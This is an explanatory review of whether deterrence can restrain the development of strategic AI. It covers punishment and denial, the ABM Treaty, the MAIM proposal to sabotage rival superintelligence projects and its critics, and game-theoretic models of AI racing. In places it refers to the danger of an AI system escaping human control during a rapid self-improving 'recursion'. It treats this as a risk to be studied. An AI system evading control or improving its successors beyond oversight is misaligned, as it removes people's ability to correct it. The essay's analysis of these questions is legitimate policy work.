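# Can deterrence work for AI, and what happens when small states and non-state groups acquire strategic AI weapons?

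## Deterrence and strategic AI weapons: the basic ideas

Deterrence means influencing how an adversary weighs costs and benefits so that he refrains from something unwanted (Center on Law and Security, 2015). It works by making the act look too costly or too likely to fail. Police and armies both rely on it, but most of the theory comes from the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear arsenals against each other. Strategists now ask whether deterrence can also restrain the holders of powerful artificial intelligence (AI), who may include small states, companies and armed groups as well as great powers. In this debate, a strategic AI weapon is an AI system, or a weapon that depends on one, that could change the balance of power or cause damage on a national scale.

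### Punishment and denial

A country that fears invasion can threaten to bomb the invader's factories, which is deterrence by punishment, or mine its own beaches, which is deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens the attacker with later harm that outweighs the gains, while denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *What Deters and Why*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, point out that denial overlaps with ordinary defence and that most real policies mix denial and punishment. They also report an old argument that denial deters better, because an attacker can see defences but has to guess whether the defender would retaliate.

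The condition for punishment to work fits on one line:

p × C > G

Here p is the probability that punishment follows, C is the harm it would do to the attacker, and G is the gain the attacker expects. All three are the attacker's own estimates, so the defender's actual resolve does not help if the attacker underrates it.

Suppose a government is thinking of seizing a neighbour's port. It values the port at 40, in arbitrary units, and gives itself a 75% chance of success, so its expected gain, G, is 30. The neighbour has an ally that could do damage worth 100. If the government thinks the ally would retaliate with probability 0.5, the expected punishment is 50 and it holds back. If it puts the probability at 0.2, the expected punishment is 20 and it attacks. The break-even probability is 0.3. Denial deters by lowering G. If coastal defences cut the chance of success to 25%, G falls to 10,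 and an expected punishment of 20 is then enough to deter the attack. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) presents a formal model of this difference, in which denial disrupts the attacker's forces while punishment damages what its civilians value.

Leaders compare attacking with their other options, which may look terrible, so G in the formula above has to include whatever the attacker expects to lose by holding back. Mazarr and colleagues give the example of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when leaders in Moscow feared losing a client state so much that they played down the risks of invading. The RAND team compared 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect other countries from attack, and studied four episodes in depth. They concluded that desperation drives aggression more often than opportunism does, and that an intensely motivated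 aggressor can be impossible to deter. They studied only states attacking states and deliberately left out non-state actors, so applying the findings to armed groups or criminals requires further argument.

### What a threat needs

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) draws four requirements for deterrence from Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books shaped nuclear strategy. A fifth comes from the study of cyberattacks.

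- The defender needs the capability to do the damage it threatens, and the damage has to fall on something the adversary values.
- The threat has to be credible. Retaliation is often costly to the side that retaliates, so governments try to show resolve in ways that would be expensive to fake, such as stationing troops in an ally's territory.
- The defender has to communicate what it will punish. Mazarr and colleagues found no failed case in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent.
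- There has to be a known culprit. Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, describes cyber threats as plentiful, often ambiguous and hard to attribute, and thinks the nuclear analogy misleads people there for that reason among others.
- The adversary needs assurance that restraint will spare it. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

In the port example, either of the last two can make deterrence fail. Say the ally would retaliate with probability 0.5 once it knew who had attacked, but has only a 0.4 chance of finding out. Then p is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and the attack goes ahead. Now say the culprit would be obvious, but the government believes it has a 0.4 chance of suffering the same damage even if it leaves the port alone. Attacking raises its expected punishment by only 10, from 40 to 50. The gain from attacking is 30, so the threat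 fails even though nobody doubts that the ally is strong and willing.

### Second strikes and mutual vulnerability

A nuclear power attacking another would first target its rival's ability to retaliate. To deter such an attack, each side needs a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When both sides have this capability, an all-out attack by either would lead to the attacker's own destruction. This situation is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

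Owning nuclear weapons does not produce that condition automatically. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a short RAND paper, showed why by assigning each side a value for three outcomes. In plainer letters than his, N is the value of no war, F the value of striking first, and S the value of waiting and being struck. Soviet leaders who put the probability of an American attack at q would prefer to wait as long as

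(1 − q) × N + q × S > F

which is the same as saying that q stays below a threshold Ellsberg called the critical risk:

critical risk = (N − F) / (N − S)

Suppose N is 100 and S is 0. If American bombers stand unprotected on a few airfields, a surprise attack would destroy most of them, and striking first might be worth 90 to the Soviet side. The critical risk is then 0.1. Soviet leaders would prefer to attack if they thought an American attack was more than 10% likely, and they might come to think so after an ambiguous radar warning. If American missiles are instead on submarines that nobody can find, striking first brings ruin and is worth perhaps 10, so the critical risk rises to 0.9. A state's first-strike incentive is the advantage it expects from attacking before its rival does. Here it is F minus S, which falls from 90 with the exposed bombers to 10 with the submarines.

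Some weapons make this worse. Ellsberg's example was American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, since a Soviet attack would destroy them first, but they would make an American first strike far more damaging. Suppose F is 60 and the new missiles reduce S from 0 to −100. The Soviet critical risk drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The American incentive to strike first also rises, Soviet leaders can see this, and each side's fear increases the other's. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Ellsberg preferred Polaris submarines and hardened or mobile missiles, which survive an attack without adding much to the ability to launch one. He acknowledged that impulsive leaders and unauthorized acts by subordinates, among other things, could break deterrence even when the payoffs favored waiting.

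Specialists aim for strategic stability. In their *Introduction* to a set of articles on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) say it exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

The same reasoning explains why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country had left after being struck, so it gives its owner more reason to strike first. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 that missile defence could set off an arms race and might provoke a first strike against the country building it. Kosygin rejected the argument, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The arms race arises because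 the rival builds more missiles to overwhelm the shield, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, which banned missile defence of a whole national territory. It allowed each side two sites, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The treaty preserved mutual vulnerability because, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each country left unchallenged the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through.

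The treaty also covered things that outsiders could see. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and similar means, and promised not to interfere with the other's checks or hide anything from them. The U.S. Department of State (1972), explaining the text to President Nixon, gave a measure for radars, the power they emit multiplied by the area of the antenna. The treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002 after the United States withdrew (NTI).

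### Three things people call a strategic AI weapon

Writers on AI and deterrence use the same words for quite different objects, and it matters which one they mean.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, does not yet exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats a project to build it as a strategic threat in itself, because its owner could speed up every later military invention. A state might gain weapons that let it subdue rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure at a stroke. Or it might nullify their deterrent, by detecting every missile submarine or building a missile defence that works. This second outcome would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. The act to deter is therefore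 building superintelligence, and the paper argues that rivals can deter it by threatening to sabotage the project.

For cyber or biological weapons made or improved with AI, the aim of deterrence is to prevent their use, as with a bomb. But the user may be a small group with no territory to retaliate against and strong reasons to stay anonymous. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would let terrorists attempt what only great powers could do before.

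The third meaning is AI inside conventional armed forces. Lonergan sorts the current and near-term uses into intelligence analysis, support for commanders' decisions, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. Most of this is ordinary military modernization, but it becomes strategic when it affects nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes how drones might follow mobile missile launchers on land while sensor networks detect submarines passing through narrow seas. A country that no longer trusted its second-strike forces to survive might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point counters that AI can also help the side that hides, for example with underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine's signature. Horowitz acknowledges that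 evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is only beginning to appear.

Lonergan thinks the first kind of deterrence faces the most serious obstacles. A government can hardly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line when it cannot say where the line is or how it would detect the crossing. G may also be too large for any threat to outweigh if everyone believes the prize is enormous. She is more hopeful about deterring particular uses of military AI in particular situations.

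### The objection that AI is like electricity

Horowitz made the best-known case against calling AI a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he called it an enabler, closer to the internal combustion engine or electricity than to a missile. The image-recognition methods that tag holiday photographs can also sort video from military drones. On this view, there is no single object on which to base a deterrent threat, and advantage depends on how well armies and economies absorb the technology. His example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies gained the advantage by using it as a mobile airfield.

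Horowitz left open who would gain from AI. If commercial research keeps leading and military uses stay close to civilian ones, the capability should spread quickly and no country will hold a lead for long. If the important military uses come from secret defence research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders could pull further ahead. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, built for single tasks such as playing the board game Go, so his article does not settle much about superintelligence. But Lonergan makes the same comparison for the large language models of 2025. She adds that even people who expect superintelligence explain its importance by its effect on other things, such as hacking or biological weapons.

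Hendrycks and colleagues reject the comparison of AI to electricity. They say it captures how widely people will use AI but fails to convey the danger to national security, and they prefer to group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which is also useful and also capable of mass destruction. The disagreement is largely about whether possessing one very advanced system could decide a contest between states before anyone had time to absorb or copy it. Electricity took decades to change economies, whereas the effect of the atomic bomb was plain in August 1945. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on AI with broad, human-like ability, covers the same dispute, discussing whether such AI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more actors. Its contributors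 do agree that traditional arms control fits the technology badly.

Several of the differences are practical. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft detected the radioactive debris, and even then some officials in Washington did not want to believe it. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues treat advanced chips as the closest equivalent to uranium, because they are a scarce physical input that governments can track. Tracking chips is not enough, though, because a finished model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

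| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countability | Satellites can count missile silos and large radars | Governments can try to track chips and data centres, but a model's abilities do not show from outside |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost |
| Visible use | An explosion is unmistakable, and tests leave traces | Use can pass for ordinary hacking or human work |
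| Speed of change | Slow enough for the ABM Treaty to set reviews five years apart | Forecasts of progress shift almost monthly |
| Who owns them | States | Mostly private companies, and anyone at all for open-weight models |
| Civilian value | None in the weapon itself, though reactors supply power | Very wide, often from the same models that armies use |

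## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the best-known proposal for deterring a bid for superintelligence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and people who debate it now call sabotaging an AI project "maiming". Under MAIM, a state that wanted to build superintelligence ahead of everyone else would expect its rivals to disrupt the attempt, covertly at first and by force if that failed. It would hold back because it could not count on finishing.

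### Why a rival would resort to sabotage

The argument starts from two ways a rival's project could threaten a state's survival. If the rival builds superintelligence and controls it, it may soon have weapons that nobody can resist. If the rival builds it and loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the rival's allies. A government watching from abroad cannot tell which danger it faces, but either one gives it reason to stop the project. Promises from the rival would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances about using superintelligence peacefully.

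The fear also depends on a large lead. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, puts China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, which is a small gap when both countries advance at an ordinary pace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the pace could change through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what it would mean to do a decade of research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. Human supervision would also be thinnest during a recursion, so the risk of losing control would be highest.

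The remaining premise is that large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get their information. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take a long time and slow the project it was meant to protect.

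If the premises hold, a government planning a bid for dominance has to assume that someone will disrupt the bid before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default condition because it follows from abilities and interests that the great powers already have, and its simplest form needs no treaty. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted that MAIM would become the default regime once nations recognized the possibility.

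Wildeford and Delaney complain that the proposal mixes a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that states will sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence and that this will restrain them. The recommendation is that states should keep their projects open to sabotage. The recommendation doesn't follow from the forecast, since a state might do well to resist a MAIM regime that it expects others to impose.

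### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the least to the most violent.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Undeclared interference sets the project back.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** The attacker disrupts AI infrastructure and makes no secret of it.
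4. **Physical attacks.** The attacker damages data centres or the infrastructure that supports them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens or strikes things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for climbing the escalation ladder one step at a time. The target gets a chance to back down before things get worse, and the attacker, who can't know in advance how well milder measures will work, finds out by trying them. Abecassis also observes that the ladder moves from deterrence by denial, which means sabotaging the project itself, to deterrence by punishment, which means attacking other targets.

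To keep this condition stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond. A country whose training run failed under a cyberattack could then recognize the attack as a warning about its AI project, and would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. They also recommend that companies build large data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.

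Governments should also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage, for reasons similar to those behind the ABM Treaty. If cyberattacks could no longer reach a country's projects, its rivals would have to either use missiles or submit, and rivals who saw the defences going up might attack before they were finished. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states only to avoid hardening that could look like a drastic escalation. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate, says that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what was going on and would have less need of missiles.

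Maintaining deterrence also requires states to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services. Attacking a data centre used to answer customers' questions would do harm without stopping a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone to tell the two apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think that minimal forms of MAIM can work without inspections, but that the more stable forms include them.

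### Destroying a project or only delaying it

In an early commentary on MAIM, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr identified a weakness in the threat of sabotage. A state that continues its AI project and is sabotaged ends up little worse off than if it had given the project up, because it loses the project either way.

A small calculation shows how demanding this makes the threat. Let V be the value of finishing first, K the cost of the project, and s the probability that sabotage stops it. A government that looks only at these three things goes ahead as long as

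(1 − s) × V > K

Suppose V is 100 and K is 5. The government goes ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 95% chance of stopping the project, so even a 90% chance would not deter it. Suppose rivals also threaten wider attacks that would do harm worth 50 to any state that attempts the project. The government would then lose 55 by going ahead, whether or not the project succeeds, so sabotage with more than a 45% chance of success would be enough to deter it.

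Abecassis describes roughly this dilemma. When winning may bring world domination and losing may mean subjugation, delay and expense will not deter a highly motivated state. To make the threat strong enough, rivals would have to move from denial to punishment, which carries a much higher risk of war. He does allow that leaders are often averse to risk, which the formula leaves out, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment or starting a conflict might deter them even when the expected value favours continuing.

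Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly delay a rival's AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if they discover interference. He compares AI sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet succeeded, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In two tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development in these exercises, though he calls this a limited sample. Such exercises reflect what players and referees believe about sabotage, so they are weaker evidence than Stuxnet.

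Wildeford and Delaney add that an owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. A determined military project might spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that progress in algorithms and hardware does not depend on big clusters of chips in known places. As both improve, developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without the giant data centres that a rival could target. It concludes that deterrence could slow AI for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

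Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A rival determined to build it whatever the consequences still has to spend money and effort on protecting the project, which leaves less for research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, above all at a recursion, may push it towards safer ones. If it ignores every warning and refuses to negotiate, other states have good evidence of its intentions and can justify what the reply calls "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state foreseeing all this would persist. Their argument depends heavily on that last claim, and the only evidence they give for it is the severity of the expected response. The "next steps" presumably belong near the top of the escalation ladder, where Abecassis expected the argument to lead.

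Their case for delay is stronger when the worry is dominance. The danger to a rival comes from the gap between the two countries, so sabotage does not have to destroy the leading project. A leader that is six months ahead loses its lead if sabotage sets it back six months. A reader defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article even counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming, since theft also narrows the gap. But if sabotage sets both sides back six months, as in the tabletop exercises, the leader is still six months ahead. When the worry is loss of control, a delay only postpones the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in that, because researchers could use the time to find better ways of keeping AI systems under control.

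### Where to draw the line

According to Wildeford and Delaney, nothing in AI development would be as clear a red line as a nuclear attack. A country could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. He expects such research to go on for months before it produces superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis objects that the help AI gives to researchers grows smoothly, so the moment when research becomes fully automatic may not stand out. AI abilities also advance together, so a company that trains a better programming model is likely to get a better AI researcher as well, even if it didn't want one. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at skills such as finding software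 flaws, and they can improve a finished model considerably through further training or added software. A foreign government has to make the same judgements from a distance. Full automation is also about as late as the line could be drawn, and some people think AI systems could improve their successors too fast for anyone to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed by saying that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply imprecise words like "reasonable". Delaney argues similarly that no one has spelled out exactly what a Russian jet or drone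 must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if it knew incursions would go unpunished. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talking fails, the first mild acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has gone too far.

These examples show that a threat can work when its limits are vague, but they are less helpful on whether a country would notice that a rival had crossed them. A country knows when its power has failed or a foreign jet has entered its airspace, and the only argument is about how serious the act was. An automated research programme inside a rival's data centre produces no such event for outsiders to see. The power grid is also weak evidence for deterrence, since rivals may have had other reasons for leaving it alone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague to use, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a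 threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations.

Maintaining deterrence is partly circular because states have difficulty observing each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but as Abecassis says, a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis likens this to blackmail and thinks states would resist. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and let verification develop out of it, although AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers reliable observation harder than they acknowledge.

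Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and a state that stays behind such a line is much further from superintelligence. The drawback is that some benefits of advanced AI would arrive later or not at all. His institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Abecassis therefore does not object in principle to backing limits with force, but he thinks Hendrycks and colleagues would use it too late. They say in their reply that inspections could eventually support earlier lines with wider margins, which leaves room for a compromise.

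Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, now doubts that any single moment will make a useful red line. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant system would need years to turn discoveries into tested drugs or manufactured weapons. If he is right, there is no red line because there is no sudden danger, and states have far less reason to sabotage one another's projects. The danger is real, and a red line at least conceivable, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion. Delaney thinks MAIM best fits a takeoff lasting months to years, which would probably give China both a reason and the time to act. In a very fast takeoff, China would have no time to react, and in a very slow one, the United States might never gain a decisive strategic advantage.

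### Acting before there is an attack

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on states sabotaging a rival's AI project while it is still being built. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for striking an enemy who is about to attack. Sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is closer to a preventive attack, though Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a rival on the verge of superintelligence is already an imminent threat.

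Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it relies on striking first, whereas secure second-strike forces removed the reason to do so. A state has to decide in peacetime, on uncertain intelligence, whether a foreign laboratory has gone too far. If it decides wrongly, it has attacked a country that was doing nothing unusual. He and his RAND colleagues had warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also noted that the threat of sabotage might make a state race faster, since a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike can use it to block their attack.

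A rival may not believe a threat of sabotage, because a state that doubts its sabotage would work and fears retaliation is likely to be bluffing. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney say the threatened state can also deter the saboteur, perhaps by threatening nuclear retaliation.

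Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence through mutual destruction work and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, known attackers and a shared understanding of the rules. They mark the other three as uncertain: whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether a retaliatory strike would succeed, and whether states can keep the technology under control. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states disrupt a project whenever they see it as an imminent threat. They also argue that attribution is unnecessary, because the risk of sabotage can deter even a government that will never learn who the saboteur was.

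The answer about attribution works for denial, because a project that keeps failing is less attractive whoever is responsible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and anonymous sabotage is a poor way to begin a negotiation. A government that did not know who had interfered with its training run, or suspected an ordinary fault, would not know whose demands to meet. A state that keeps its sabotage covert is safer from reprisal but gives up much of the signal that declared sabotage could send.

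MAIM also has an assurance problem, because a state has to trust that rivals will read its restraint correctly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM would work only if all the main governments already believed in it. They recall a worry from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. A government that did not know about the new rules might keep expanding its data centres in good faith and see the first act of sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

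The RAND researchers called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits a bid for total dominance instead, and that states threatening to stop such a bid are defending themselves. Most people do not yet see it this way. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is a normal, legitimate activity today, while firing missiles at data centres is considered unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials grasp the danger, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney notes that milder steps, such as cyberattacks, would be a smaller change because states already carry them out against each other.

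Hendrycks and Khoja argue more broadly that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Even if no one had proposed MAIM, states would fear a rival's superintelligence, misread its progress and consider striking first. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Declared steps, inspections and regular talks would at least make states' responses to these pressures more orderly.

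That defence depends on the forecast that states will resort to sabotage anyway. If they would otherwise have left each other alone, a doctrine of sabotage adds a danger. The evidence so far leans against the forecast. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI. Mazarr later found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think in these terms, and that Chinese experts mostly treated AI as a gradual contest in which using the technology mattered as much as having the best model. However, covert sabotage would leave little public trace, and both governments might change their minds if one suddenly pulled ahead.

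Delaney has estimated probabilities for the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252). The figures are one analyst's judgement, and he notes that they interact, since China is less likely to act if it expects American escalation. Delaney co-wrote one of the best-known critiques of MAIM, but he still considers this outcome a serious possibility.

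### If only missiles would work

The ladder is safest while its lower steps work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what happens if those steps stop working. States may protect frontier AI projects with far better physical security than companies have today. The projects may also use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws in their own software, and AI could make surveillance good enough to catch most covert sabotage. If these defences succeed, a state could enforce MAIM only with missiles.

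The danger then comes from mistakes as much as from aggression. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To uphold deterrence, the government considers a missile strike that would risk nuclear war. This could happen even with imperfect defences, if one worried state lacks the skill to get through them or cannot do enough damage once it does. They add that even countries with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks in wartime, which suggests that the middle of the escalation ladder may be weaker than MAIM assumes.

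Hendrycks and Khoja respond by advising against hardening. They argue that a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation, and that projects which stay visible and vulnerable are safer for everyone. But whoever is ahead would find this advice hard to follow. A company that leaves its networks open to foreign intelligence services will struggle to keep its model weights from criminals, and preventing the spread of dangerous AI is another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' own strategy. A government would also have to tell its voters that it was deliberately leaving a vital industry exposed to a rival's attack. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted something similar with missile defence, but they could see each other's radars and launchers, and the defences they gave up did not work very well.

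Wildeford and Delaney sketch the opposite course, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress, and promises massive retaliation for any attack on those projects. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without agreed rules. It also keeps open the possibility of an American victory, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to find intolerable.

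Mazarr also proposes hardening, but combines it with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could and keep its own AI close to the frontier, so that it had less reason to panic. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres, power grid and other vital systems, so that it could survive an attack and retaliate. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium, and it is meant to restore the guaranteed retaliation that MAIM lacks.

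Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. If Mazarr is right that advantages will arrive slowly and unevenly, both plans remove much of the reason to strike first. But if a recursion can produce a decisive strategic advantage within months, both plans leave the side that is behind with no way to stop it, and a promise not to attack is unlikely to hold.

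## Models of racing and striking first

Whether a promise to hold back will last depends on what each side could gain by breaking it. Analysts can work this out under stated assumptions using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They give each state a few options, put a value on every outcome, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no state would gain by changing only its own.

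### Prisoner's dilemma or game of trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. One country will be first to build AGI, defined here as AI able to replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI, misuse by non-experts, and war.

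Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.25 and c is 10. Each cell gives country 1's expected payoff and then country 2's.

| c = 10 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whether country 2 holds back (70 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 30). The same is true for country 2, so in this prisoner's dilemma both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. In the next case, c rises to 30.

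| c = 30 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it still accelerates. There are two equilibria, and the countries reach the better one only if they trust each other. The dividing line between the two games is

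(0.5 − x) × (A − B) = c

The left side, 20 in this example, is what a country gains by improving its chance of being first. When it is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and when it is smaller, they are in a game of trust. With c at 30, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below one in three. With c at 100, that threshold rises to four in five. A greater shared danger therefore makes restraint easier, but both countries accelerating is always an equilibrium, because once its rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does and can still improve its chance of being first by accelerating too.

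Abraham and colleagues also extend the game to allow for the possibility that AGI takes years to arrive. AGI has some chance of arriving each year, and until it does, both countries earn something from the AI they already have. In the example with c at 10, accelerating alone brings an extra 10 when AGI arrives. If each country picks a pace and keeps to it, and the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, joint restraint holds only if it earns each country at least 1.1 a year more than accelerating alone would until AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, restraint must earn each country at least 10 a year more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer. The condition is demanding even at 10%, since a country that accelerated alone would normally expect better products and more revenue before AGI arrives. Restraint is more likely to hold if countries can respond to a breach by accelerating permanently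 themselves, but they have to detect the breach first.

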